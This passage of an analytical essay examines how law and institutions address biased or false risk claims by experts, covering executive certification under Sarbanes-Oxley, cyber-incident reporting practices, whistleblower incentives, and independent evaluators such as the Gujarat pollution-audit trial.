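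Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but objected to the rule on omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on her judgment of how much investigation is enough. If she honestly thought her inquiry was adequate, she hasn't misled them, though she may have committed malpractice. Scalia worried that investors would attack any opinion that proved wrong by calling the investigation behind it inadequate. His approach would be more predictable for honest experts, but it would also protect many biased ones, because an expert who wants to reach a conclusion is likely to think the supporting inquiry was sufficient. The majority's approach fits sincere bias better because it depends on what a reasonable investor would expect.

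### Personal certification of accounts

Many people contribute to a company's statements, which makes it hard to prove that any one of them knew a statement was false. In the summer of 2002, American regulators and legislators tried to solve this problem by making senior executives personally vouch for their companies' accounts. On 27 June, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of hundreds of large companies to certify their figures under oath. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act then required managers to certify quarterly statements as well, and added criminal penalties for false certification.

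An executive who has sworn to the figures can't easily say later that they were somebody else's responsibility. If she doubts them, the personal risk of signing gives her a reason to ask questions first. But an executive who sincerely believes inaccurate figures can sign without hesitation.

Studies of how certification affected share prices have had conflicting results. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, by Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem, examined 688 companies whose executives had to certify by 14 August 2002. Neither meeting nor missing the deadline had a noticeable effect. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) found that certifying companies had positive abnormal returns on average, meaning that their shares did better than expected.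 The paper presents this as a sign that the oaths had made the accounts more credible.

Neither result shows whether certification made executives more honest. Changes in share prices measure what investors learned from the certificates. If investors already knew which companies to trust, prices would barely move, even if some executives had corrected their accounts for fear of punishment. If investors were worried about sincere mistakes, an oath would reassure them less, because it is mainly evidence of what the executive claims to believe.

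Mastrolia (2009), in *Has Sarbanes-Oxley improved quarterly financial reporting quality?*, examined abnormal accruals in companies' accounts. These are the part of reported profit that comes from accounting adjustments rather than cash and is unusual given the company's performance. Large abnormal accruals can be a sign that managers are manipulating earnings. After the certification rules took effect, quarterly reporting improved at companies that had managed their earnings aggressively beforehand.

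An effective penalty for lying would produce this pattern, since the companies with the most to hide changed their behaviour, but other explanations are possible. Companies with extreme accruals in one period often have more ordinary ones in the next, even if no law changes. The Act also introduced audit inspections and higher penalties for fraud around the same time, and executives had just watched Enron and Andersen collapse. Accruals also cannot show whether managers had stopped lying or had started checking figures they used to believe. The evidence suggests that the reforms as a whole improved some companies' accounts, but it is weak evidence that certification itself did.

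The requirements were also expensive. A related section of the Act required managers and auditors to give assurances about companies' internal controls over financial reporting. Moore and colleagues cite a forecast that companies would spend about $5.8 billion complying with that section in 2005, and say it was unclear how the benefits compared with the cost.

### Fewer written doubts

Because discovery turns written doubts into evidence, it also gives companies a reason not to write them down. The best evidence comes from cyberattack investigations. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others who respond to attacks. After an attack, a company usually hires specialists to find out how the intruders got in and how to stop it from happening again. All 23 lawyers in the study said they did not always encourage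 these specialists to write a final report, and about half said they normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

Some lawyers especially wanted to avoid written recommendations. If investigators list nine improvements and the company makes only three, the other six could become evidence of negligence after another attack. Several lawyers said they were less likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor, so the companies with the most to learn may keep the worst records.

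Lawyers often thought that spoken advice was enough, but many investigators disagreed. They told Schwarcz and colleagues that complicated recommendations are hard to convey aloud and the people who hear them may soon leave the company. Technical staff also find it harder to get funding for improvements without a document to show senior managers. In a company that relies on spoken advice, discovery could increase belief error, because a director who never reads an engineer's doubts may sincerely believe that the system is safe.

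The interviews can't establish how common these practices are or exactly what causes them. The researchers didn't record the conversations, and they recruited some participants through referrals. Lawyers and investigators also have a stake in the question, since investigators sell reports and lawyers benefit from controlling the response. Still, the lawyers had little reason to exaggerate a practice that reflects badly on them.

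Assessments made before an attack are a closer parallel to risk claims about a new product, and the interview evidence on them is more mixed. Several lawyers said they tried to prevent alarming reports or tone them down, and one had told investigators to leave a damaging assessment in draft. However, most participants thought fear of lawsuits rarely stopped companies from testing their security, because the benefits of finding weaknesses were much greater than the legal risk.

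### Legal privilege

Companies can also keep written doubts out of court by putting lawyers in charge of internal investigations. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product immunity protects material prepared in anticipation of litigation. If a lawyer hires the investigators to help her advise the company, one or both protections may cover their findings.

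The protection is uncertain. Premera Blue Cross, a health insurer that suffered a data breach in 2015, tried to withhold technology audits from the previous two years. The court didn't allow it, because the audits were a normal part of running the business, and having lawyers supervise them didn't make them confidential. After a court ordered Capital One in 2020 to hand over a breach report, some lawyers tightened their procedures. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that his law firm now sometimes hires the investigators without making the client a party to the contract, and recommends that the client pay them from its legal budget.

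Other lawyers responded by producing fewer written reports. One said that he used to have them in about 75% of cases and now went without them in at least 75%. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* describes similar advice from a law firm, which suggested that companies consider having no investigative reports or severely limiting who sees them. Uncertain privilege can therefore leave both the court and the company with less information than a clear rule either protecting reports or requiring their disclosure would.

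Schwarcz and colleagues propose keeping investigators' work after an attack confidential, whether or not a lawyer hired them, but requiring the company to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Companies could then discuss their failures candidly without hiding what happened. For risk claims, a similar rule might protect engineers' internal debate about a test but require the company to release the results. The drawback is that a plaintiff could no longer use the email in which the team leader wrote "4%".

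### Vaguer claims

Omnicare warned the Supreme Court that companies would stop offering opinions if they could be liable for omitting facts about the basis for those opinions. Kagan replied that nothing indicated that existing liability for misleading statements had done this. She reasoned that companies want to sell their shares, and that they can protect themselves by explaining the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it is. She added that discouraging misleading opinions would be a good thing. Her argument is plausible, but she cited no study that had measured whether companies disclosed less.

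Her opinion also gives companies a reason to be vague. She observed that a chief executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse implies a more detailed investigation than one who says she believes she has enough to meet demand. A company that isn't sure of its investigation is therefore safer with the second statement. By the same logic, a risk claim of "low" may be safer than "1%", although it is less useful to the public and harder to compare with what the team believed.

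The direct evidence of vaguer language is about internal documents. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they removed dramatic wording from security assessments and asked investigators to avoid adjectives and adverbs in breach reports. One former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want him to write that a particular server was vulnerable. Some of the edits may have made the documents more accurate, since lawyers complained that security firms exaggerate dangers to sell more services.

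Vague claims and missing records also weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, an engineer who stood to gain $100,000 by lying had a 15% chance of a $1 million penalty, for an expected penalty of $150,000. If lawmakers double the penalty and her company responds by keeping fewer records, cutting the chance of detection to 4%, the expected penalty falls to $80,000, which is less than her gain. Nobody has measured how far detection falls when penalties rise, so this may rarely happen. But lawmakers who increase penalties have good reason to also require companies to keep relevant records, such as complete test logs, and to punish those who destroy them.

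## Whistleblower protection

When a company stops writing down its doubts, its employees still remember them. If the product team agrees in a meeting that the risk is 4% and then tells the directors it is 1%, investigators may never find an email about it, but everyone who was in the meeting knows that the directors were given a lower figure. Whistleblower laws make it safer, and sometimes profitable, for one of those people to come forward.

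How much this raises the chance of detection depends partly on how many people know. Suppose *n* people know about a lie, and each independently has a probability *s* of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

If ten people know about a lie and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 40%. If only two know, it is just under 10%. The engineer in the earlier example could gain $100,000 by lying but faced a $1 million penalty if caught. If every report led to the penalty, she would tell the truth when ten colleagues knew, but might lie when only two did.

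The formula probably overestimates the risk of a leak from a large group, because colleagues influence each other. Someone who sees nine others keep quiet may decide that keeping quiet is normal.

### What has to happen before someone reports

How likely an insider is to report depends on whether she knows about the gap, recognises it as wrong, has a channel to someone who can act, and expects her career to survive reporting it.

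Employees often meet the first condition. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) point out in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing, and that employees learn about them through their ordinary work. Outsiders such as stock analysts have to look for signs in financial reports.

Recognising the problem can be harder. A new engineer who sees her team discard bad test results may assume that every team does this, especially if her colleagues seem untroubled.

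A reporting channel is of little use if nobody acts on the reports. In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied lawsuits that accused companies of defrauding the American government. According to the employees who sued, most companies ignored the problem when told about it, about 10% tried to cover it up, and only 6% opened an internal investigation. Companies in general probably respond better than this, since an employee whose complaint leads to a proper investigation has less reason to sue.

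The fourth condition covers future jobs as well as the current one. After James Bingham exposed problems at Xerox, his lawyer said that Bingham would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

### When the whole team believes the figure

All four conditions fail if everyone on the team sincerely believes what the team reports. Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 10%, but the members believe it is 4% and report 4%. There is then no reporting gap for anyone to know about. The members may know that they checked the test rig only after bad results, but they don't recognise this as wrong because each check seemed sensible at the time. Since nobody thinks there is a fraud, nobody uses the fraud hotline or needs protection from retaliation.

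The exception is a dissenter who looks at the same results and thinks the risk is 10%. She can't report a lie, because her colleagues believe their figure, but she can expose their error if somebody competent listens. NASA had potential dissenters of this kind, working engineers who thought the loss of a shuttle was far more likely than their managers did.

A dissenter can be in a weaker position than someone who reports a lie. Her colleagues honestly think she is wrong, and a manager who takes her off the project may believe he is responding to poor judgment, not punishing her for speaking up.

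Some whistleblower laws could protect an engineer who says only that a product is more dangerous than her colleagues think, but others cover only reports of certain offences. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain related offences, none of which her warning describes. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 covers information about crimes and breaches of legal duties, but also information suggesting that somebody's health or safety is in danger, so it could protect her even if she accuses nobody of breaking the law. American railway workers have similar protection when they report hazardous conditions.

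Reports of danger are harder to investigate than reports of violations. An inspector can often establish whether a company deleted failed tests. But if two engineers disagree about whether the risk is 4% or 10%, she needs the expertise to interpret the results herself to decide which estimate is better.

### Four ways to protect or encourage insiders

Bans on retaliation let an employee sue an employer who punishes her for reporting. They can restore her job or lost pay, but often only after a long dispute, and they don't reliably prevent retaliation. The False Claims Act, the American law behind the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues studied, bans retaliation, yet employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases. More than a third said the company had fired them.

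Anonymous channels can prevent retaliation by hiding the whistleblower's identity. They work less well when few people know the reported information, because the employer can guess who disclosed it. Anonymity can also make it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions, which matter in complicated cases. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a group of whistleblowers who met its staff many times and eventually shared about $12 million.

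Limits on confidentiality agreements protect employees' ability to report to regulators. An employee who has promised never to discuss company business may fear that the company will sue her if she calls a regulator. SEC rules forbid companies to use such agreements to stop people from contacting the agency about possible violations. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) counts 11 enforcement actions over attempts to impede whistleblowers, some of which involved restrictive agreements. The rules remove this threat but don't give employees a positive reason to come forward.

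Cash awards can compensate an insider for a damaged career, and they give her a reason to look more closely at something she might otherwise have accepted as routine. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects in cases where these exceed $1 million. Awards also give the insider a stake in finding wrongdoing, which could bias her judgment in the opposite direction from her colleagues'.

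Awards do little for the dissenter because they are paid as a share of sanctions. If she persuades a regulator that the risk is 10% and the company fixes the product, she may have prevented a disaster, but she gets no award because the company wasn't sanctioned.

### Who exposes large frauds

Dyck and colleagues studied shareholder lawsuits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. They excluded suits that courts had dismissed, suits that companies had settled for less than $3 million, and several other types, which left 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004. They then searched news coverage to identify who first prompted each exposure. For Enron they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

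Companies' internal governance exposed about a third of the frauds. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%. The employees' true share may be higher, because insiders may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists who exposed frauds.

The study can't show how well employees expose lies in particular. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, so the researchers could not separate deliberate fraud from gross negligence or mistakes.

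The researchers did find signs that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, which makes whistleblower awards under the False Claims Act more likely. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. But the sample contained only 27 employee whistleblowers, and healthcare may differ from other industries in ways the researchers didn't measure.

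One study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. Its data ended two years after Congress passed the Act, so this is only weak evidence that bans on retaliation don't work.

### What cash awards change

Dey and colleagues had a better test of whether awards matter. Between 1994 and 2012, three appeals-court decisions increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act, but each applied only in its own part of the country. The researchers used more than 5,000 lawsuits to compare courts covered by a decision with other courts.

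Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits after a decision raised their incentives. The Justice Department investigated the average case for 36.5% longer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of more valuable information. The percentage of cases that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the percentage that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. The incentives seem to have produced more useful reports, although the effects were modest.

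The two studies give different impressions of what happens to whistleblowers. In the older one, only 17 employees' names became public, and 82% of them said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly. Dey and colleagues traced up to 1,168 whistleblowers and compared them with similar people at the same companies. The whistleblowers' annual incomes were 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500, and the difference persisted ten years after the lawsuit. In the short term, they were also more likely to face court judgments and liens, which are creditors' claims on a person's property. The researchers found no meaningful difference in social outcomes such as divorces.

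These income figures are approximate, because the researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood. A whistleblower who took a pay cut but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing. The people who expected to suffer most probably never reported wrongdoing, so both studies may also understate what a typical insider would face.

Dey and colleagues estimate that a whistleblower could expect an award of about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years, ignoring interest. However, this average includes some very large awards. In an earlier version of the study, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) reported that only 30% of the cases had ended in a settlement, so many whistleblowers probably lose income and receive nothing.

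Whistleblower awards might also deter fraud. In research described by Chicago Booth, Lee estimated that state laws modelled on the False Claims Act reduced a company's probability of accounting fraud by 7%. The SEC's award programme, which began in 2011, had a similar effect. Spagnolo and Nyreröd survey the research on awards in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* and call the evidence "rather encouraging".

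The SEC's average whistleblower award fell from $8.82 million in fiscal 2023 to $1.25 million in fiscal 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) puts the total for fiscal 2026 at more than $158 million for 65 people, or about $2.4 million each. Enforcement actions fell by 24% that year, to 348. Because awards come from the sanctions in successful cases, this drop could reduce the number of awards in later years.

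Stephen Kohn, who chairs the National Whistleblower Center, argues that small awards won't persuade senior executives to come forward. He may be right, since executives have more income to lose. But the average award is a poor guide to what any of them can expect, because partway through fiscal 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the award money.

### False reports, leaked secrets and lost candour

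Critics worry that awards encourage people to make baseless accusations. Regulators do receive many reports of doubtful value. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The SEC can permanently bar people who make three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year, but people who are barred can still send tips. Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblowers' lawyers blame artificial intelligence for a surge of tips, though they think some of these may lead to compelling cases.

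The lawsuits give less support to the critics. Dyck and colleagues found a lower share of frivolous suits in healthcare, where awards were more likely, than in other industries. In the later study, higher incentives led to more settlements as well as more accusations. A settlement doesn't prove that an accusation was true, because companies sometimes pay to end weak cases. But the Justice Department also joined a larger share of the lawsuits when incentives were higher.

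Insiders may also reveal legitimate secrets, such as a product's design. One solution is to protect reports to regulators more strongly than reports to the public. False Claims Act lawsuits are filed under seal, so the Justice Department can investigate before the company knows about them. But excluding the press altogether could leave some frauds hidden. Dyck and colleagues found that the media exposed 13% of the frauds revealed by sources other than a company's internal governance, and 24% when larger cases were given more weight.

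A third worry is that employees will go straight to the government and leave the company no chance to fix the problem. Dey and colleagues found that when incentives rose, the share of whistleblowers who reported internally first did not fall. The SEC may also pay a larger award to someone who used the company's internal system.

These findings don't settle whether awards make colleagues less candid with each other. An engineer who thinks a teammate might report her for money may stop voicing half-formed doubts in meetings. Dey and colleagues studied only complaints that reached the authorities, so they couldn't tell whether people had stopped raising such doubts at work. If people do stop, awards could increase belief error even while helping to uncover lies.

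### When the insider is wrong

An insider often can't be certain that she is right, so whistleblower laws commonly protect a "reasonable belief". Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, she must actually believe what she reports, and her belief must be one that a reasonable person with the same training and information could hold.

Suppose an engineer tells the SEC that her team hid failed tests from investors, but the missing results actually belonged to a different product. She can keep her protection if the test log made it look as though results had disappeared. She would lose it if she had invented the accusation to avoid dismissal, and she could lose it if she sincerely suspected fraud only because she disliked her manager. Protection requires a reasonable belief as well as a sincere one, so it excludes some sincere but biased accusations. A reasonable mistake still earns no award, because it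 leads to no sanctions.

It can be hard to tell whether a report of danger is wrong. If an engineer puts the risk at 10% and no accident happens, her estimate may still have been right. To judge it, a court would have to consider the results she had seen and how she had interpreted them.

The company could respond that nine other engineers saw the same results and believed the risk was 4%. If all nine own shares, their agreement is weak evidence that her estimate was unreasonable. If a court used her teammates as its model of a reasonable person, it would build their bias into the legal standard. Engineers with no stake in the launch would make a fairer comparison.

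A whistleblower law that covers only reports of violations protects an engineer who reasonably but mistakenly suspects fraud, but it may not protect a colleague who correctly warns that the product is dangerous. This gives dissenters a reason to accuse their colleagues of lying when they think those colleagues are merely wrong.

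## Independent evaluators and the separation of judgment from stake

Engineers with no stake in the launch could estimate the risk themselves, as well as give a court a fair standard of comparison. Their estimate would help even when everyone on the team sincerely believes the team's own figure.

### Why trying to be fair is not enough

An engineer who wants to correct her own bias has to know how large it is. Reviewing the test results again won't tell her, because she still hopes for the same answer and the results she discarded last time are no longer included. Professionals still tend to trust that effort will correct their bias. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic psychologists, who assess defendants and offenders for the courts, have named "will power" and introspection as ways to correct biased thinking. They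 also see more bias in their colleagues than in themselves.

In their 2010 experiments, Moore and colleagues tested how far effort can reduce bias. In one, 112 people worked on the sale of a fictional company in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The buyer and seller each publicly valued the company, and their agents endorsed the valuation or suggested changes. The agents also publicly stated the most the buyer should consider paying.

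Each agent, who had been told to be as impartial as possible, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and any agent who came within $3 million of that earned an extra $3.

The two sides disagreed as much in private as in public. In public, the sellers' agents put the buyer's maximum price $7.4 million higher than the buyers' agents did. In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, a difference of $7.8 million. Private valuations like these are close to a direct measurement of *b*, the believed estimate. Investigators of real risk claims almost never get such a measurement.

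The agents recognized some bias in their private valuations, rating their role's effect at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But they badly underestimated its size. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, when their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. Correcting for all the bias they admitted to would have removed about 3% of the error.

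Agents' private valuations did not differ significantly whether they received a flat fee, a share of the outcome, or the chance of further business from their principal. In another experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their principals, from anonymity to a few minutes of conversation. That made no significant difference either. Having a side seems to have been enough to bias the agents' valuations. But each experiment had only 56 agents, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of payment or acquaintance.

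The stakes were small, the setting was artificial, and nobody risked prosecution. Moore and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents may instead have wanted their private answers to agree with what they had already said in public. They suspect that working professionals feel this pressure more strongly. If they are right, an engineer who has publicly vouched for a product is a poor choice to reassess it later, even if she has since sold her shares.

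The researchers also tested 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, using five cases that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but these auditors had reason to be wary of bias, because they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen after its collapse and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias".

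Half of them worked out their own figures before seeing the company's, a procedure similar to the independent assessments that Moore and other colleagues recommended in 2006. The order made no detectable difference. Asking a reviewer to form her own view first may still be good practice, but in this experiment it did not offset the effect of working for the company.

### Selection, pay, dismissal and later jobs

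A reviewer can depend on the people she reviews in several ways, and separation has to deal with each of them.

The first is selection. Suppose ten honest evaluators would estimate a product's risk at between 1% and 19%, averaging 10%. A company that has some idea of their views and chooses its own evaluator can hire the one who says 1%. She would give the same estimate if a regulator had hired her, but the public still gets a figure a tenth of what it should be. Choosing an evaluator at random would give 10% on average.

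Selection also makes real cases hard to interpret. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* notes that most studies of bias among experts rely on patterns in actual cases, which can't show why the experts favoured the side that hired them. Lawyers may have influenced the experts or chosen ones who already favoured their side.

Pay is the most obvious tie between evaluators and those they evaluate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

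An evaluator who is paid a fixed fee from a public fund may still want to please the company she evaluates if it can replace her. Fixed terms and compulsory rotation weaken this incentive, since the company can't offer years of further work to someone who has to leave soon. Three former chairmen of the SEC supported mandatory rotation of audit firms before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but the Act didn't require it.

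Finally, the evaluator may hope to work for the company one day. A waiting period makes that prospect more distant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act imposes a one-year wait when members of an audit team move into certain senior posts at a client. Longer bans would separate evaluators from companies more thoroughly, but would also make evaluation an unattractive career for anyone who expects to return to industry.

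Removing one of these ties can leave the others just as strong. In the laboratory, the agents who were paid flat fees had nothing to gain from their principals' success but still sided with them.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues removed the selection problem by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. Half thought they were consulting for the prosecution and half for the defence, but all scored the same files.

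Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* describes how the researchers made the setup convincing. They offered experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on the scoring methods in exchange for paid work for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. The experts returned some weeks later and met a real attorney. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he was a retired lawyer who spoke to each of them for 15 minutes as a member of one side or the other, then left them to review their files.

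On a checklist of psychopathic traits, the prosecution's experts gave scores about three points higher than the defence's on the three main cases. The largest effect in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, an effect that size would mean the average prosecution expert scored the offender as more dangerous than about 80% of the defence experts did. The difference was smaller on a second instrument, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. Murrie stressed that not every expert showed the bias and that most people in the field try to be objective.

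The experiment doesn't show what the experts privately believed, so some may have knowingly skewed their scores to suit the client. They had less reason to do so than experts in a real trial, who may want the same lawyer to hire them again.

Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Participants read a letter from the defence, from the lawyer for the alleged victim, or from the court. Credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but participants working for the defence gave more importance to evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim did.

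Half the participants also used a structured method that intelligence analysts developed to avoid premature conclusions. They listed the evidence in a grid, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method had no significant effect on the ratings or the choice of evidence. Otzipka and Volbert describe two earlier sets of experiments that shared the same letters. Only one produced a bias towards the hiring side, and in that one, asking people to consider both kinds of evidence failed to remove the bias.

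Participants who worked for the court did not differ significantly from either side in the evidence they chose. Working for the court may have reduced bias, but the experiment couldn't show that it did. Murrie and colleagues had no neutral group. These studies are stronger evidence that attachment to a side distorts judgment than that neutral experts reach the right answer.

In *Blind Expertise* (2010), the law professor Christopher Robertson proposed that parties to a lawsuit get expert opinions through an intermediary, so that the expert doesn't know which side she is working for. The intermediary would choose a qualified expert, pay her, and send her the case file. The party could discard an opinion it disliked, or present one it liked in court and tell the jury how it had been obtained. Robertson and David Yokum later tested the idea on mock jurors and found that a blinded expert roughly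 doubled a side's odds of winning. If real jurors reacted the same way, lawyers would have a reason to use blinded experts even if no law required it.

Blinding is harder to apply to a risk claim about a new product. An expert reading a medical file may not know whether the patient or the doctor sent it, but an evaluator who receives a company's test results can guess that the company wants a low figure. Removing the names and mixing the results with those from other products might help when the products are similar. A company could also consult five blinded evaluators and publish only the lowest estimate, unless it had to disclose how many it had consulted.

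### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest field evidence on separation comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports.

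Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

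- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

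Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check them. These auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers' repeat readings showed 59% of plants over it. The auditors also put 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

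Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Better auditors taking the new jobs can't explain this, because some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the plants they had been assigned to. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particle readings fell in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

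The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came almost entirely from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator enforced the limit. It rarely shut down plants that were slightly over, but it often cut off the electricity or threatened closure when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, so accurate reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear a penalty.

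The researchers tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive because both depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Separation and deliberate lies

The Gujarat results complicate the argument for matching safeguards to distortions, which assigns structural separation to sincere bias, because much of what separation reduced there looks like deception. An auditor might sincerely persuade himself of a generous reading of an ambiguous accounting rule, but he would find it much harder to believe in a measurement he never took. Some auditors may have written down whatever figure seemed normal without considering whether it was true, but under *Derry v Peek* such indifference can also be fraud.

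In the deterrence model, separation works on liars because it reduces the gain from lying, *G*, whereas penalties, discovery and whistleblowers raise the expected punishment, *q* × *F*. Once a plant can't choose, pay or dismiss its auditor, a favourable report no longer earns the auditor future work, so he has much less reason to write one. Removing the stake also weakens sincere bias, because a stake can distort beliefs as well as motivate lies.

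A defender of the matching argument could fairly reply that the trial bundled separation with deterrence, since the repeat readings were a way of catching false reports and the bonuses were a kind of penalty for them. The researchers introduced the changes as a package and could not measure the effect of each one. They think the parts depended on each other, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and a firm known for leniency would still attract clients if repeat readings were the only change.

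Auditors under the new system reported more pollution in the first year, when nobody had announced any penalty for inaccuracy, though they knew about the checks and may have feared losing the work. The pollution they reported rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when bonuses for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the evidence is weaker than that from the rest of the trial because the researchers did not randomise who received them.

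The trial also provides little evidence on how well separation corrects sincere bias, because measuring particles in a chimney follows a standard procedure that leaves an honest auditor little room for self-serving judgment. The laboratory studies show that having a side biases honest judgment, and the field trial shows that cutting ties to a client reduces false reports. Nobody has yet shown in a comparable field trial that experts without such ties make better judgments about an ambiguous risk.

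An ambiguous risk would also be harder to check. In Gujarat, a second engineer could visit the same chimney ten days later and check the first engineer's result. If one evaluator puts the risk of an accident at 1% and another puts it at 10%, no quick measurement can show who is right, so a regulator can't easily pay a bonus for accuracy. Without that bonus, a careless evaluator earns the same flat fee as a careful one.

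### Why disclosing a stake is a weak substitute

Separation is expensive and unpopular with the people it constrains, so professions and regulators often settle for disclosure. The team would then publish its 1% figure with a note that its members own shares, and readers could take that into account.

To adjust the figure correctly, readers need to know how much the team's stake has shifted it, and the note doesn't include that information. The true risk could be 1.5% or 15%, and the team members can't help much, since people underestimate their own bias.

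Disclosure can also change what advisers say. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they could see only briefly and from a distance. An adviser who had examined the jar more closely gave each person a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the person's estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who profited from high estimates suggested about $20 when they kept this conflict of interest secret and about $24 when they disclosed it. People who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but by too little. Recipients' estimates were about $17 without disclosure and about $18 with it, so disclosure left them slightly worse off.

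Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the listener to discount their advice. Others may have felt entitled to put their own interests first once the listener had been warned. Either way, much of the exaggeration was probably deliberate, so the experiment is better evidence of how disclosure can widen the gap between what advisers believe and what they say than of how it affects sincere beliefs.

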